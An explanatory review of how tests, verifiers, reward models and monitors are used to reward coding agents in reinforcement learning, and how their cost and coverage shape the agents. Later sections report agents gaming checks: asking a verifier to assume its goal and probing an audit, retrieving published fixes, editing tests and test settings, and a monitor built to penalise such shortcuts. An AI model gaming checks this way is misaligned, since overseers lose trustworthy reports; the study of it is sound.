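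Amazon has more detailed measurements. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a service that created 3.1 million sandboxes, or isolated environments, for 122 training runs in two weeks. They traced what held up each training step in one set of these runs and in three controlled experiments. Running the tests accounted for 8–11% of the step's time with one test suite and 38% with two, so a builder who adds a second suite for more coverage could spend a much larger share of each step on testing. The sandboxes cost only an estimated 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs, so a slow check is expensive mainly when it leaves the GPUs waiting. This may explain why *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) still calls test execution an important bottleneck.

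The time a check takes also depends on the system that runs it. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) ran the same command sequences on single containers, hosted sandboxes, containers managed by the scheduling system Kubernetes, and cloud virtual machines. The time from requesting a new environment to running the first command varied by a factor of up to 110, with hosted sandboxes fastest and virtual machines slowest. When the work included downloading a repository, applying a patch and running tests, the difference between those two shrank to a factor of about 1.9.

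The fastest system took 23.4 seconds to run 150 actions, and the slowest took 42.5. A million attempts would take 6,495 and 11,811 machine-hours respectively, a 1.8-fold difference. These figures exclude the time spent running the model and calculating rewards, so the relative difference across a whole training run would be smaller. All the authors work at Daytona, which provides such sandboxes.

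Here the cost of running the same commands nearly doubles, with no intended change in coverage. A new environment can also change the verdicts. Yan and colleagues ran 500 reference patches, all known to be correct, under various conditions. The verdicts on 15 patches varied with the conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outgoing network access.

### Comparing a patch with the known fix

Some builders avoid running code altogether. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) argued that the cost of execution and the lack of ready-to-run environments made test-based rewards hard to apply to real projects. The team, mostly at Meta, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on bug reports whose accepted fixes were already public. An answer in the wrong format received a reward of −1. Any other answer received a reward from 0 to 1, based on how similar the text of its patch was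 to the accepted one.

They calculated similarity with a standard Python function, which finds matching stretches of text, doubles their total length and divides by the combined length of both texts. Suppose the accepted fix is the single line `if n > 0:`. The function gives these scores:

| Model's line | Correct? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `if n > 0:` | Yes | 1.00 |
| `if 0 < n:` | Yes | 0.56 |
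| `if n < 0:` | No | 0.89 |

The wrong line scores higher than a correct alternative because it differs from the reference by only one character. In a long patch, such an error would barely lower the score.

A similarity score doesn't measure whether a patch compiles, fixes the bug or breaks something else, or whether a different solution works just as well. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this last problem and say it may keep the model from exploring alternatives. However, because there are no tests, the model can't earn reward by tampering with them.

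Similarity to a good patch is still informative. When Wei and colleagues gave the models the right files and asked for a repair, the trained model solved 34.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 29.6% for a version trained to imitate worked examples and 16.6% for the original model using majority voting. They also tried rewarding only exact matches with the accepted patch, but real patches vary so much that the average reward stayed near zero.

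Wei and colleagues' best-known result, 41.0% on the same benchmark, relied on executing code. For each problem, the system generated 500 patches and ran tests to help choose one. This was feasible for an evaluation of 500 problems, but during training the model received no feedback from running code.

### Predicting the test result

An execution-free reward model scores an agent's attempt by reading it instead of running its code. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) trained one to read the full record of an agent's work and answer yes or no to whether it had solved the task. The score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". They labelled the training examples by running tests on a large collection of finished attempts. Once trained, the model can score any number of new attempts without further test runs.

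The reward model may miss a fault that appears only when the program runs, such as a crash caused by an unusual library version, unless the code or the agent's own test output reveals it. Its training labels also limit what it learns to penalize. If the tests never measured start-up time, the labels would not teach the model to give a lower score for a slow start.

A reward model can also work well in one use and fail in another. Shum and colleagues compared two that were almost equally good at picking the best of several finished attempts, improving results by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When used as rewards for reinforcement learning, one produced steady progress and the other made training collapse. The second was worse at separating good attempts from bad across the whole range, and its probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of 21 percentage points, compared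 with about 8 for the first. Picking the best attempt requires only that it score highest, but in training every score affects what the model learns.

Shum and colleagues then trained an agent with the tests alone, with their final reward model alone, and with both. With the reward model alone, the agent improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower score on SWE-bench Verified, probably because some of the reward model's scores were wrong. On four other benchmarks, it did about as well as with the tests alone. The combination did best, reaching 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified against 51.8% for the tests alone.

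The combined reward gives an attempt 1 for solving the task, 0 for failing or −0.5 for not finishing, then adds the reward model's score, which is between 0 and 1. A failed attempt can therefore never outscore a successful one. But if all eight attempts at a task fail the tests, they still get different scores, so the model being trained can learn from a group that would otherwise provide no training signal.

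This improvement doesn't reduce test execution, because the combined reward runs both the tests and the reward model on every attempt. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a comparable addition, in which the model being trained also compares its own finished attempts. Training took about 20% longer than with tests alone on the same GPUs.

### Making an expensive check faster

Other builders keep the slow check and look for ways to speed it up. Zhou and colleagues do this for machine-learning code by using miniature datasets. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) runs the tests without containers. This cut environment storage to between 5% and 15% of the usual amount and made rewards faster to compute, while the trained agents performed about as well.

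In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team had the harder task of judging web pages, which people use by clicking, scrolling and filling in forms. The team decided it was impractical for an AI agent to test a page by choosing each action after seeing the result of the last, because this requires many model calls and small errors add up. To use fewer calls, the team has one model plan every action in advance, a browser carry them out, and a second model judge the recording. This can still reveal a broken button or animation, but a fixed plan can't follow up on a surprise, such as an unexpected error message, so it probably detects less than a human tester would.

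Formal verification is more demanding than testing because a program verifier tries to prove that a program meets a precise specification for every possible input, whereas tests try only a few. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with two verifiers, one for the language Dafny and another, Nagini, for Python. Agents could call the verifier repeatedly during an attempt, and its results also determined their reward.

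Nagini is slow to start because it has to load a Java virtual machine and a separate proof system. Ma and colleagues kept these processes running between calls, which cut the delay per call about tenfold. They also reused results for unchanged programs and ran the verifier while the model was generating text for other attempts. For their 35-billion-parameter model, a training step took about an hour on the Dafny tasks. Updating the model took just over half of that and generating text about a third. Computing rewards, including all the verifier calls, fit within the remaining time.

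The verifier also has a time limit, 30 seconds for Dafny and 90 for Nagini, and a timeout counts as a failure to verify. As with DeepSWE's tests, this can penalise correct work, but here the delay is in finding a proof, and the program itself may be fast. The reward therefore favours programs that are easy to prove correct, which might lead a model to choose a plain loop over a cleverer algorithm or to add more hints for the verifier.

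Ma and colleagues used the verifier's detailed output to give agents partial credit for each part of the specification they proved. On held-out Dafny tasks that required both a program and its proof, this raised the share of verified solutions from 66.1% to 93.5%. Rewarding only complete proofs raised it to 71.0%.

Even a proof verifies only the program it is about. In the Python tasks, agents proved properties of a small program that represented the behaviour a bug fix should produce. Ma and colleagues also asked them to patch the real repository and ran the project's tests on the result. When agents had help from a second model that specialised in proofs, the share of bugs they fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5% over training. Without that help, they got better at the proofs, but the number of bugs they fixed showed no statistically clear trend.

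Speeding up a check doesn't always speed up training. Yan and colleagues kept sandboxes ready for grading, which cut the typical wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 but required 2.46 times as much reserved processor time. After the first step, training was 8.7 seconds faster per step on average, but the margin of error was about 30 seconds either way, so the true effect could have been zero.

### Limited evidence about behaviour

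Builders explain why they chose a check more often than they study how it changed the agent. Most report a benchmark score, which usually comes from tests much like the ones used to compute the reward. That score can rise while the agent gets worse in ways the tests don't check.

Together AI gives examples in which DeepSWE's agent considers unusual inputs and looks for existing tests to run before submitting. These examples are selected, and Together AI didn't train a second agent with a 30-minute limit for comparison. Ma and colleagues describe an agent that faced an impossible specification and told the verifier to assume what it was supposed to prove. A separate audit rejected the answer, and the agent then reasoned about whether a differently worded assumption would be accepted. Such violations became rare during training, which suggests that the audit worked, but the audit's cost had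 little to do with the decline.

The Qwen Team's web-page experiment comes closest to linking a check that takes less work to run to a change in behaviour. When the reward came from judges given only source code and screenshots, or screenshots alone, models learned to write longer and longer styling and scripting code to raise their scores. With the browser-based judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. That judge takes more work to run, but it also detects things the others can't, so its wider coverage may account for all of the improvement.

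Yan and colleagues ran six pairs of training runs to compare two ways of grading. In one, a limited pool of reusable sandboxes made about half of all gradings wait, typically for 39 seconds. Agents trained this way solved 2.3 percentage points fewer held-out tasks. But the training tasks and security settings also differed, so they couldn't attribute the drop to any single change. Isolating the effect of a check's duration would require keeping the tasks and tests the same and varying only how long the tests take or how long the system waits for them.

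## Training experiments on how long a check takes

Machine-learning engineering comes close to that kind of test. An agent writes a program that trains a predictive model, and the only way to score the program is to run it. A simple model might train in one second and a complex one in two minutes. How long the check takes therefore depends on what the agent writes, and training could teach the agent to avoid good solutions just because they take longer to run.

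Yang, He-Yueya and Liang reported signs of this in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (September 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model with 3 billion parameters, on 12 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from Kaggle data-science competitions. They picked tasks where the model could already produce a valid submission within 128 tries, because otherwise it would have had nothing to learn from. Each task had its own training run, which took one to three days on eight GPUs. The model wrote a short plan and a complete program, and the reward for a working program was its score on the task's test data.

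The training was asynchronous. Many workers ran programs at once, and a central learner updated the model as results arrived, without waiting for the slowest. Speed is the main reason to train this way. *LoongSage* (2026), which describes a Baidu training framework, reports a controlled comparison in which asynchronous training ran up to 1.4 times as fast as alternating between running attempts and updating the model.

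### Running times collapse

In one of the tasks, Random Acts of Pizza, the agent predicts the probability that an online request for a free pizza will succeed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1. During training, the average running time of the agent's programs fell drastically. The agent settled on logistic regression, a simple statistical model that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, took longer and scored 0.65.

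Running time clearly fell, but the agent lost only 0.01 in score by not using the random forest. That is about the standard error (0.011) that Yang and colleagues report for their final score on this task over three runs. Slower programs could do somewhat better. After training with Yang and colleagues' improvements, the agent wrote one that tried 96 combinations of random forest settings, ran for 115 seconds and scored 0.66.

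### The explanation and the remedy

Yang and colleagues argue that fast programs get more updates per hour. Suppose the model chooses a program with probability π, the program takes Δt seconds, and training lasts T seconds. They estimate the number of completed samples as

n ≈ π × T / Δt

Each sample produces an update proportional to its advantage, so the total reinforcement a program gets is its number of samples times their average advantage. If the model is equally likely to write a 1-second program and a 100-second one, 1,000 seconds of training would produce 500 samples of the fast program and 5 of the slow one. With equal advantages, the fast program would get 100 times as much reinforcement.

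They correct this by multiplying each update by the program's running time. The fast program counts for 500 × 1 = 500 and the slow one for 5 × 100 = 500, so the two have equal weight overall. To avoid very large updates, they divide each running time by the average for the batch (the set of samples behind one update). That average is about 2 seconds in this example, so the weights are roughly 0.5 and 50, and the slow program still counts 100 times as much per sample.

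### Do fast programs really get more updates?

In this example, the 500 fast programs take 500 seconds in total and so do the 5 slow ones. That would be right for a worker that divided its time equally between the two. But the model divides its choices equally, and a worker that runs whatever the model chooses next will spend 99% of its time on slow programs. Over a long period it completes about as many of one as of the other:

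| Length of period | Fast programs completed | Slow programs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 seconds | 10 | 9 |
| 100,000 seconds | about 990 | about 990 |

These are averages for one worker. In the first minute, the worker typically finishes one fast program and then gets stuck on a slow one. After that, the counts differ only because of the program still running. In general, the denominator in the formula should be the average running time of all the programs the model chooses. This average is the same for both.

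The conference version of the same paper (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2026) adds a proof that weighting by running time removes the bias. The proof assumes that completed samples appear in proportion to π/Δt. The algebra is correct under that assumption, which fails for workers that simply run one program after another. If fast programs were over-represented in training, something else must have removed the slow ones.

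### How slow programs go missing

The algorithm in Yang and colleagues' paper contains a likely cause. In each round it starts m × B programs, waits until B of them finish, and updates the model on those. The batch size B was 128. Suppose m is 2, each program has a 50% chance of being fast, and the learner discards whatever is still running. An average batch would then contain about 3 slow programs instead of 64. If the chance of being fast rose to 60%, fewer than one batch in a thousand would contain a slow program. If m is 1, the learner waits for every program and this bias disappears. The paper's list of training settings doesn't include m.

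Asynchronous training doesn't have to discard unfinished work. In *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), the learner also takes the next B attempts that finish, but these may come from several earlier versions of the model, so a slow attempt can enter a later batch. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) describes a similar setup for research agents, where each free slot immediately starts a new investigation and finished ones collect in a buffer. Both setups resemble the worker in the table above, whose counts even out over time.

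Even these systems may start with a bias, because short attempts finish first. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on training a language model, warns that this could teach a model spurious links between response length and reward. To counter this, it takes length into account when choosing the attempts for each batch.

Slow attempts can also arrive too late to use, because the learner may have updated the model several times by the time a 100-second program finishes. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) studied a rule that admits an attempt only if the model that produced it is at most k updates old. If the learner updates every 30 seconds and k is 2, every 100-second program misses the cutoff. If k is 8, they all meet it. But in experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, larger values of k slowed early learning, and 8 slowed it most. Solar Open 2's training system applies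 its limit to individual tokens instead, so it can keep a long attempt and ignore only the parts that are too old.

*VenusRL* (2026) presents the case against a lasting bias toward short attempts. This training system gives priority to groups of attempts that it expects to finish soon, but it also limits how far the workers can run ahead of the learner. With a batch size of 128 and a maximum age of two updates, about 3 × 128 = 384 attempts at most can be outstanding at once. Short attempts can overtake a long one for a while, but no new ones start once the limit is reached, and the long attempt gains priority as it ages. The argument works only if the system waits for old attempts instead of discarding them.

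Yang and colleagues also mention time limits, which can do more damage than a shortage of samples. In their experiments, a program that failed completely scored −10. If a timeout counted as such a failure, the random forest that scored 0.65 would need to time out only about once in a thousand runs for its average reward to fall below the logistic regression's 0.64. The agent would then earn more reward by choosing the logistic regression, which runs faster.

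### When extra updates help

Extra samples of a program make it rarer rather than more common if its advantage is negative. Suppose the advantage is the reward minus the average reward, and the model writes the 0.64 and 0.65 programs equally often.

| Other programs | Average reward | Advantage of fast program (0.64) | Advantage of slow program (0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all programs fail (−10) | −4.68 | +5.32 | +5.33 |
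| None fail | 0.645 | −0.005 | +0.005 |

When half of the programs fail, both working programs are far better than average, so the difference between them hardly matters and the one sampled more often spreads faster. When none fail, extra samples of the fast program push the model away from it. Uneven sampling can therefore entrench a fast program early in training, when failures are common, even though a slower one is slightly better. By the time most programs work, the slow one may be too rare to recover. This would fit the pizza result, though no experiment isolates the effect.

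### What the correction achieved

Yang and colleagues report that weighting by running time improved the best solutions by an average of 3.85%, but they give no margin of error. In the example they plot, the agent without this weighting settled on logistic regression and scored 0.62. The agent with it found gradient boosting, which builds many decision trees in sequence, and scored 0.67.

The evidence from the pizza task is weaker. In a separate comparison, the agent scored 0.643 when it always had to solve the task from scratch, about the same as the fast logistic regression. It scored 0.663 when half of its training prompts asked it to improve an earlier solution. If the weighting was active in both runs, as seems to have been intended, the weighting did little on this task without the improvement prompts.

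Running times kept falling even with the correction. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because high-scoring programs tend to be fast. If so, much of the original collapse may have been useful learning.

Weighting by running time can also overcorrect. If a system keeps every attempt, the number of samples already reflects the model's choices. In a batch with 64 one-second programs and 64 hundred-second ones, weighting would give the slow programs 99% of the total weight. This wouldn't always favour them, since a bad slow program would also be discouraged 100 times as strongly. But while failures are common, a slow working program would be reinforced much more than a fast one with the same score, so even a pointless pause in the code could spread. The continued fall in running times suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale.

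When slow programs really are missing, weighting can't reliably make up for them. In the example with m at 2, about half of the batches would contain no slow programs to weight. In a batch with 3 slow programs and 125 fast ones, the slow ones would get 71% of the weight instead of the half they should get, and the update would be about as noisy as one based on six equally weighted programs. Keeping the unfinished programs and using them later would be simpler.

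### Partial credit from program logs

A program that trains a good model but saves its predictions in the wrong place fails just as a program that can't load the data does. A reward based only on the final score gives the agent no reason to prefer the first. Yang and colleagues therefore gave credit for intermediate steps. Before running each program, they asked a second copy of Qwen2.5-3B to insert statements that print progress messages:

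- imported packages
- loaded data
- defined model
- training loss
- trained model
- testing loss
- predicted test labels

The training system searched the program's output for these messages and added 0.1 to the failing score of −10 for each one it found. A program that loaded its data and then crashed would get −9.8. A program that produced a valid submission got its actual score, generally between −1 and 1.

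This partial credit improved the best solutions by 22.06% on average, nearly six times as much as weighting by running time to correct for slow checks. Without it, one training run on a plant-disease task never produced a valid submission. The method gets more information from a run that has to happen anyway, but it requires an extra call to a small model.

An agent could print "trained model" without training anything, and the search would still find the message. Yang and colleagues used two safeguards against this. The copy that inserted the messages stayed fixed during training, so it couldn't learn to give out credit. All seven messages together were also worth only 0.7, far less than the usual gain from a valid submission.

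The second safeguard has a gap on tasks where lower scores are better, because the reward on those tasks was the score with its sign reversed. On one of them, predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, the untrained model had scored 11.48 when prompted to solve the task. The reward for that score would be −11.48, so a valid but very poor submission would have received a lower reward than a crash.

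In another case, the task was to find the words in a tweet that best support its sentiment. The benchmark scored answers by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. Instead of using machine learning, the agent copied this formula into its program and used it to search each test tweet for the best phrase.

The published code compares each word of a tweet with the whole tweet. Every word gets the same similarity, one divided by the number of distinct words, so the search returns the first word. The program doesn't use the correct answers, and its score fairly measures how well that rule works. But the task was meant to produce a different kind of solution.

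Yang and colleagues blame the limited feedback. Partial credit doesn't penalise such a program directly, since any valid submission gets its actual score whether or not the program trained a model. It can help indirectly by rewarding failed attempts at machine learning for getting further, until an attempt works and beats the shortcut. The agent's best score on this task was 0.596 after training with all the improvements, compared with 0.027 for the untrained model.

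### Replacing the data to make the check faster

Zhou and colleagues at Meta made every check fast instead of correcting for the slow ones. Their method, SandMLE (April 2026), creates new machine-learning tasks with only 50 to 200 training examples each. The 60 MLE-bench tasks they were based on averaged about 4.09 million. A typical execution took 14.3 seconds instead of 196.2, which is more than 13 times faster.

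Zhou and colleagues used language models to invent whole tasks. Taking a small sample of each original dataset would have been easier, but Kaggle's medal thresholds depend on how human competitors scored on a fixed test set, so they lose their meaning if the test set changes. One model extracted the structure of an existing task and moved it to a new setting. Another wrote code to generate the data according to a hidden rule, with some noise, and ran several simple solutions to set the medal thresholds. Two more wrote the scoring program and the task description. Of the 1,200 candidate tasks, 912 passed all the automatic checks, and training used 848 of these.

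For example, one task that asked for the species of animals in photographs became a task about damage to city roads, with 147 artificial images blurred as if taken from a moving vehicle.

Each attempt could earn up to 1 point of reward:

| Achievement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Used the required reasoning format | up to 0.1 |
| Produced a valid submission | 0.3 |
| Beat the median threshold | 0.1 |
| Reached bronze | 0.2 |
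| Reached silver | 0.2 |
| Reached gold | 0.1 |

These milestones add up, so a correctly formatted attempt that reached bronze earned 0.7. Zhou and colleagues also trained models with a reward of 0.1 for the format and 0.9 for gold. With that reward, the largest model won medals on 3 of the 22 tasks in MLE-bench-lite, the benchmark's easy portion, compared with 6 under the milestone reward. The middle model won 4 instead of 5, and the smallest won 3 instead of 5. Both rewards need the same executions, so this comparison, like the one for partial credit, shows the value of getting more information from each run.

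### Results on full-sized tasks

The main results also come from MLE-bench-lite, which uses real datasets and includes none of the 60 original tasks. Zhou and colleagues compared SandMLE with training the models to imitate solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and with doing both. The models earned medals on the following numbers of tasks, out of 22.

| Qwen3 model | Untrained | Imitation | SandMLE | Imitation, then SandMLE |
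|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 14 billion | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 30 billion | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Zhou and colleagues report improvements over imitation of 20.3% to 66.9%, but this amounts to only one or two more tasks per model. All three models improved, which makes luck a less likely explanation, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. The number of tasks with valid submissions rose from 15 to all 22 for the largest model and fell from 15 to 14 for the smallest.

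The experiment shows that fast checks make this kind of training practical. It didn't include a model trained on full-sized datasets for comparison, so it's unclear how much was lost by using tiny ones.

### What tiny datasets may not teach

A program can load 100 examples into memory, retrain from the beginning after every edit and try hundreds of settings, but doing the same with 4 million examples could exhaust the memory or the time limit. With that much data, a good engineer would first test the program on a small sample, save intermediate results and stop unpromising runs early, but an agent has little reason to learn these practices from SandMLE's training.

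Training an agent on small datasets may teach it the wrong preferences. Large neural networks usually need a lot of data, so simpler methods often win on a hundred examples. During training, Zhou and colleagues allowed each execution 90 seconds and ignored any attempt that took longer, so the model never got a reward for a slower solution. The final evaluation allowed four hours, 160 times as long.

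Small test sets also make the reward noisy. If a solution is right 60% of the time and the test set has 30 examples, its measured accuracy will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. An error of that size could easily change which medal the solution earns.

The gains on MLE-bench-lite show that some of what the models learned carries over to larger datasets. Changing the agent's software gave mixed results. SandMLE trained the models in a simple loop of reasoning and running code, and Zhou and colleagues also tested them with AIDE and AIRA, two programs that organise an agent's search for solutions. With AIRA, training raised the 14-billion-parameter model from 2 medals to 5 and the 30-billion one from 4 to 6. With AIDE, the smaller model rose from 6 to 7, but the larger stayed at 3 and its gold medals fell from two to one.

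They then used MLE-Dojo, a collection of 62 other Kaggle tasks. Its main measure, HumanRank, is roughly the percentage of entries on the human leaderboard that the agent beats. The last column below estimates how good the valid submissions were. It is HumanRank divided by the share of submissions that were valid, assuming an invalid submission scores zero.

| Model and agent software | Valid submissions | HumanRank | HumanRank per valid submission |
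|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, MLE-Agent | 27% → 40% | 9.6 → 12.6 | 35 → 31 |
| 14 billion, AIDE | 74% → 76% | 37.7 → 37.9 | 51 → 50 |
| 30 billion, MLE-Agent | 71% → 84% | 29.1 → 38.6 | 41 → 46 |
| 30 billion, AIDE | 60% → 77% | 26.0 → 28.7 | 44 → 37 |

HumanRank rose in all four cases, though barely in the second. In three, the valid submissions were no better on average than before, and the whole gain came from producing more of them. The additional submissions may have been on harder tasks, which would lower the average even if the model had not got worse at anything. Writing a program that runs and saves its predictions correctly is much the same job with a hundred examples as with a million, so that skill seems the most likely to carry over from tiny datasets.

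## Training experiments on what a check covers

In the machine-learning tasks, a program's running time affected how soon its score arrived. In competitive programming, running time can also decide the score, because a program that exceeds the time limit fails. Small inputs rarely expose a slow method because almost any program can sort ten numbers quickly, while sorting ten million quickly takes an efficient one. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) used this to train models with checks that differed only in what they could detect.

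### Six rewards from one set of tests

The reward for a program y was

Rₖ(y) = 1 if y passes every test whose input is shorter than 10ᵏ characters, and 0 otherwise.

Zheng and colleagues trained a separate model for each k from 2 to 6, and another on all the tests. With k = 2, a program only has to handle inputs under 100 characters, so trying every possibility often works. The rewards are nested, so a program that passes all the tests also earns the reward under every k.

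The models in each comparison started from the same weights and trained on the same problems. The 32-billion-parameter models worked in three settings. In pure reasoning, the model reasoned about the problem and wrote a program without running anything. In tool use, it could call Python tools up to six times before writing the program. In agentic coding, it had a terminal and up to 72 rounds of interaction. The pure-reasoning experiment was repeated with a 7-billion-parameter model.

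Every model then faced the same held-out problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, with all of the benchmark's tests. The researchers ran each program on the tests from the smallest input to the largest, stopped at the first failure and gave the program one of four labels:

- correct, if it passed every test
- resource-limit failure, if it ran out of time or memory
- correctness failure, if it gave a wrong answer or crashed within those limits
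- format error, if the output contained no readable program

This design varies what a check covers, not its cost. Large inputs presumably take longer to run, but cost was never the reason a model went without a check.

### Faster programs, more wrong answers

In all three settings, models trained without the large tests wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory on hard problems. For pure reasoning, Zheng and colleagues repeated the training three times with some of the rewards. The averages for the 32-billion-parameter models follow.

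| | Trained on inputs up to 1,000 characters | Trained on all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Resource-limit failures, hard problems | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| Correctness failures, hard problems | 37.5% | 49.0% |
| Solved, all difficulty levels | 61.7% | 61.6% |

Training on all the tests halved the failures that large inputs expose, but wrong answers and crashes rose by at least as much, and the share of problems solved barely changed.

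Wang and Huang's model predicts that training with small tests leads to neglect of speed, but it also implies that a complete check should give a better result. The final evaluation used all the tests too, so one would expect the model trained on all of them to perform best.

A likely explanation is that the model could rarely solve many of the hard problems, whichever tests it was trained on. Suppose a model can write either a slow program that is right 80% of the time but always times out on the largest inputs, or a fast algorithm that it gets right 2% of the time. The slow program earns reward far more often on small tests but never on the full tests, so training on the full tests favours the fast algorithm. A model that switches to the fast algorithm will solve only 2% of such problems, and nearly all of its timeouts will become wrong answers.

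The results fit this account. Of the hard problems on which the model trained on the smallest tests ran out of time or memory, the model trained on all the tests failed 43.7% on correctness instead. The trade-off also depended on the model's ability, since it appeared only on hard problems for the larger model but began at medium difficulty for the smaller one.

A timeout can hide a bug, so some of the programs counted as slow may have been wrong. Zheng and colleagues reran them with 100 times the time limit, and 16% to 40% passed every test, depending on the setting and the reward. A language model judged most of the rest. In total, 5% to 32% of the resource-limit failures were found to be correctness failures. This changed the numbers, but the trade-off remained.

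The benchmark gives no credit for a program that is too slow or one that gives wrong answers, but users may care which they get. Someone with small inputs can use a slow, correct program, while someone who needs answers within a second can use neither. Zheng and colleagues therefore got a different agent by using a fuller check, but whether it was better depends on what people do with programs that fail.

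More tests do not guarantee a fuller check either. An older training set, CodeContests, has more tests than the newer set used here, but few of them have large inputs. Models trained on CodeContests had resource-limit failures on 28.9% of hard problems, compared with 15.8% for models trained on the newer set.

### The same warning, two responses

Zheng and colleagues also compare individual attempts by two tool-using agents, one trained on tests with inputs of up to 100 characters and the other on all tests. One problem asks for the largest palindrome with n digits that is divisible by k, where n can be 100,000. Both agents began by counting down from the largest palindrome. They then ran their programs on a 100,000-digit case, a habit from earlier training that had rewarded such stress tests, and both programs timed out after 60 seconds.

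The agent trained on small inputs submitted the slow program anyway. The other rewrote its program to keep track of remainders, which cut the time to about half a second, and passed. The check inside the loop gave both agents the same information, but only one had trained with a reward that depended on it. (These are selected attempts. The second agent solved this problem only once in five tries, and the first never did.)

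In another problem, horizontal bars fall through a grid until something stops them. Both agents first tried a clever method that gave wrong answers on the sample case. The agent trained on small inputs then switched to simulating every step and passed all five attempts. The other agent used its whole tool budget on variants of the clever method and failed all five.

That success looks suspicious, however, because the problem allows a grid of 200,000 by 200,000. Moving a single full-width bar from the top to the bottom of that grid would take the simulation at least 40 billion cell checks, which no Python program could do within a normal time limit. The benchmark's tests evidently leave out such cases. If this happens often, the final evaluation understates the advantage of training on large inputs.

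### Moving past the trained models

Partial credit didn't remove the trade-off. Zheng and colleagues tried a reward of one-sixth for each of the six thresholds a program passed, which equals the average of the six original rewards. Like the others, the resulting model traded slow programs for wrong ones. Yang and colleagues' partial credit had helped machine-learning agents a great deal, but it rewarded steps that any good solution needs. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a slow program could earn most of the credit without getting any closer to a fast algorithm.

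A more successful approach works on the weights after training. If θ_small and θ_all are the weights of the models trained on small inputs and on all tests, a new model has the weights

θ(α) = (1 − α) × θ_small + α × θ_all.

Suppose one weight is 0.10 in the first model and 0.14 in the second. Setting α to 0.5 gives 0.12, halfway between them. Setting α to 2 gives 0.18, which doubles the difference from the first model. Doubling the difference for every weight exaggerates whatever the extra tests changed.

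In the tool-use setting, as α rose from −0.5 to 1.5, the share of hard problems solved barely changed, while resource-limit failures fell and correctness failures rose. At more extreme values, the models increasingly used up their token limit without producing a readable program. On 141 medium and hard problems that both models solved, the model trained with α at 2 wrote programs that ran on average 1.14 times as fast as those from the model trained on all tests. Where the original program took more than a second, they ran 1.30 times as fast.

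The total stayed flat, but models solved different problems at different values of α. They solved 24% of hard problems at every value, 47% at only some values, and 29% at none.

Extrapolation can strengthen a check's effect without adding tests, which could help when the strictest feasible check isn't strict enough. But it requires a second training run with a deliberately weak check, and one pure-reasoning run took about 44 hours on 256 GPUs. The method also can't separate speed from correctness, because the two models differ in both. So far, Zheng and colleagues have tried it on test strictness only in competitive programming, where input size is a convenient scale for strictness.

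### When the tests don't match the task

Unlike competitive-programming problems, tasks taken from real repositories often lack precise statements, and their tests may measure something other than the stated task. *The Verification Horizon* describes a task whose whole description was "do-while loop", although its tests also required bitwise operators. Another task was to fix an import error, but its tests covered unrelated physics calculations, so fixing the bug had no effect on the reward.

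The Qwen Team judges a check by its scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Scalability mostly means low cost, and faithfulness is close to coverage. Because most checks fall short on at least one, the team tried four kinds of reward: tests for bug fixes, a browser-based judge for web pages, user feedback for everyday work, and an agent that evaluates whole projects.

For bug fixes, the team first used an agent to filter out bad tasks. The agent explored each repository, ran commands and decided whether the description was clear and whether the tests matched it. On tasks labelled by people, its best configuration judged whether the tests matched with an F1 score of 81%, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Each inspection averaged about 27 rounds. Inspecting every attempt this way would take a lot of compute, but each task needs only one verdict, which holds for all attempts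 at it.

Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. Faulty tasks were especially common among those that a model never solved, so some tasks that seemed difficult were faulty, and attempts at them were wasted.

### Monitoring how an agent passes

Testing the finished code can't show where it came from. The Qwen Team found agents looking up the original fix online, searching the project's history for it, editing tests, and changing the settings that control which tests run. The team had already removed later commits from the repositories and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it.

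Agents that retrieved a published solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Those that tampered with the test settings passed 41% of the time. That rate may be low because the tampering didn't work, or because agents tamper more when they are stuck on a hard task.

The team then added a monitor to training. It examined the commands, network requests, file edits and final patch from each attempt, and reduced the reward when they matched a known shortcut. At regular intervals, a reviewing agent did a slower check of a sample of attempts, mainly ones that had passed or had triggered the monitor, and looked for new shortcuts to add to the list. The monitor then checked every later attempt for those shortcuts too.

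The table gives averages over three SWE-bench benchmarks. The first row is the sum of the other two.

| | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |

The monitored model's test pass rate was almost 8 percentage points lower, so a developer who looked only at pass rates would have chosen the other model, which cheated on more than a quarter of the tasks.

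The rise in clean solutions overstates the gain in ability, because the unmonitored model could probably have solved some of the same tasks honestly. The fall in hacked solutions may also be overstated, because the same monitor was used to penalize hacks and to count them, so any shortcut missing from its list would have counted as clean. Still, the unmonitored model's clean solutions fell sharply late in training while its pass rate stayed high, so more of its passing solutions were hacks as training went on. The experiment changed what the check covered but didn't vary its cost.

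### Judges, users and whole projects

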